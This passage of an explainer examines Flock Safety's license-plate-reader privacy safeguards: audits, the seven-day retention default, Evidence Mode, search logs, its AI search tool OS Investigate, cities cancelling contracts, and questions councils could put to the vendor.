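Reviewers also need time, and the Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing Norfolk, says understaffing there has prevented any effective review. Only 13 states require police to audit plate-reader searches, according to the Policing Project. Some departments have their own rules. A police supervisor in Fort Collins, Colorado, audits the system monthly, and Raleigh requires officers to document each search with a case, warrant or dispatch number.

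Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management that supervisors should compare the reasons officers give for searches with the case records, and audit searches at random times. They should look especially for searches involving officers' partners, relatives and acquaintances. He thinks the certainty of a review deters officers more than a severe penalty does.

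Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice calls Flock's package "window dressing" because officers still decide whom to search for, a decision he thinks judges should make. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) also calls for warrants. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who now advises agencies and vendors, told the Post that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to an active threat. That is a weaker reason to skip a judge when police want to search two weeks of old scans.

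### What the seven-day default changes

The new default applies only to new police customers, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). Existing police customers keep their current periods unless they change them. Langley told Bloomberg that the company rarely adds new cities, so the default alone will affect few places.

Langley chose seven days because more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate happen within a week. That is good evidence that many departments could manage with less data. A department can still keep scans for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. The ACLU recommends keeping them for 48 hours, and a New Hampshire law requires police to delete them within minutes, according to a law professor quoted by Security Management.

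EFF notes that Flock has sometimes charged for longer retention, so cost may keep some cities at seven days. Flock also offers a free feature called Evidence Mode to departments that adopt the shorter period. It keeps scans that would otherwise expire.

Flock has described Evidence Mode in two ways. Langley says detectives can use it to preserve "specific" data for an active investigation. But in a statement quoted by Marlow, Flock said that "when a search is tied to a case number, that data is preserved." If that happens automatically, the new rule on case codes would undermine the shorter retention period, because nearly every search would have a code and its results would be kept. A pattern search that returned 40 vehicles would then preserve the scans of all 40, even if the detective ruled out 39 of them the same day.

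The witness prompt searches the past 14 days by default, twice the new seven-day limit on keeping scans. Private cameras could fill part of that gap, because the new retention default doesn't apply to the shopping centers and homeowners' associations that share scans with police. A council that chooses seven days should also ask Flock to shorten the prompt's default search period. Otherwise detectives will be able to cite the 14-day search as a reason to keep scans longer.

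### Copies in case files

The retention limit doesn't cover copies that officers save elsewhere. Flock's contract with the City of Everett, Washington, defines the retention period as the time that data stays in cloud storage, and lets officers download it during that period. In Fort Collins, the 30-day limit doesn't apply to data that officers export as evidence. Flock Safety's *Flock Evidence Policy* (2026) explains how to authenticate downloaded images after the originals have expired.

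Police need to keep copies of scans they use as evidence, because a prosecutor can't present a deleted photograph in court. But OS Investigate can search case files. If a detective saves a list of 40 vehicles in a case file and only one turns out to be relevant, a later search might find the other 39 long after Flock has deleted the original scans. How long those copies last would depend on the department's own rules for keeping evidence. A sensible rule would require detectives to remove vehicles they have ruled out, while keeping a sealed record for the defense.

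### Whether the safeguards cover OS Investigate

It is unclear whether any of the August safeguards apply to OS Investigate. Langley's announcement doesn't mention the tool, and a few days later Flock told WIRED that the tool was separate from its plate-reader product. Langley did promise case codes for "all law enforcement searches," which is broad enough to include OS Investigate. But the rest of his announcement is about plate readers, and The Next Web reports that Flock designed the new controls around searches that a person starts.

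In OS Investigate, the language model may run ten searches to answer one request from an officer. Flock would have to decide whether the case code covers all ten, whether Audit Assistance counts them as one search or ten, and whether a lockout also stops searches that are still running. The answers a department got for plate readers may not apply to OS Investigate.

### What a log of a joined search should record

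Each agency that uses Flock can get a log of the searches that other agencies run on its cameras. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Flock removed the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle's features and the typed reason from this log. Flock said the change would protect active investigations and officers' safety. That concern is reasonable if the logs become public, but the change means a town can no longer see who searched its cameras or for which car.

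Flock Safety's *How Flock Protects* says the officer's own department can still see who ran each search. That leaves the checking mainly to the department, which has the most reason to avoid embarrassment. Van Pelt also says Flock doesn't log searches that its filters reject. If so, a reviewer would miss an officer who tried three forbidden reasons before entering one the filters accepted.

No published account describes OS Investigate's own log. A record of the officer's wording, the model's searches and the results would be a start. As a matter of analysis, an auditor would need some further details:

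- **The prompt as edited.** Flock's original wording should appear beside the officer's, with the case code and any rejected attempts.
- **The sources queried.** The log should name the owner of each database and camera, and give the dates that the available scans actually covered.
- **Everyone returned.** This includes people the officer ignored. A defense lawyer could then learn that 39 other drivers matched as well as the client did.
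- **What the officer did next.** The log should show which records the officer opened, saved, shared or added to a hot list, and the case file should show whom police then contacted or stopped.

A log of plate searches is least likely to include the last item, the records an officer opened. If a detective runs a witness search for a real robbery and then opens only the record of a former partner, the prompt and the case code will both look proper.

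Such a log would show where people had been, even after Flock deleted the scans. It could also contain details that nobody meant to include. Van Pelt describes a log in which someone had pasted an entire entry about a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth, into the case number field. A department could reduce the risk by logging record numbers instead of names and addresses, letting only auditors and courts read the full version, and blocking OS Investigate from accessing it.

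### How cities have responded

Many cities have dropped Flock rather than rely on better controls. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports a count by Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, of 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Rankin and Lauer cite another group's count of more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions between January and mid-August, which also includes suspended and rejected contracts. Both counts are small compared with the more than 6,000 communities that have Flock cameras.

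The council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 in August to stop using the plate readers after weeks of study and public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). The council in Newburgh, New York, voted in September to end its contract (Guerra, 2026, *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*). In November, the council in Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 not to renew its contract after dozens of residents spoke against Flock at a hearing (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*).

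The council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced on December 2 that the city would let its Flock contract expire on December 25, citing broken public trust, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026). San Diego hasn't made a final decision, but a council committee voted unanimously in October to advance a proposal to cancel the city's contract, McWhinney reports in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (2026).

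The city council of Albany, California, let its Flock contract end in September and also rejected a replacement contract with Motorola for fewer cameras, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). Residents' concerns about privacy and immigration enforcement would have applied to either company's cameras.

These decisions were about plate readers, not OS Investigate. Their reach is also limited, because a neighboring town's cameras will still photograph residents who drive there. A city that leaves Flock may not get all of its data back either. Berkeley's police oversight board warned that the city's contract gave Flock a perpetual license to keep anonymized data derived from the city's records (City of Berkeley, 2026).

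The Berkeley board also described a case in Mountain View, California, where police found that Flock had turned on a statewide search setting without telling them. More than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year, and the chief shut down all 30 cameras in February 2026.

### Questions to ask before buying

A council or auditor could put these questions to Flock and the police department, and get the answers written into the contract or the department's policy:

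1. Do case codes, Audit Assistance and the lockout apply to OS Investigate, which Flock calls a separate product?
2. Does the software check that a case code is genuine, given that an earlier filter accepted "hehehe"?
3. Who reviews a flagged search if the officer is the chief, as in Braselton?
4. How many hours a month will someone spend reading the logs, given the understaffing alleged in Norfolk?
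5. Will Flock change the 14-day prompt to match the city's retention period?
6. Does Evidence Mode keep every result of a search or only the scans a detective selects?
7. Can Flock remove fields from the logs without the city's consent, as it did in December 2025?
8. Can Flock change who is able to search the city's data, as it reportedly did in Mountain View?
9. What may Flock keep after the contract ends, given the license in Berkeley's contract?
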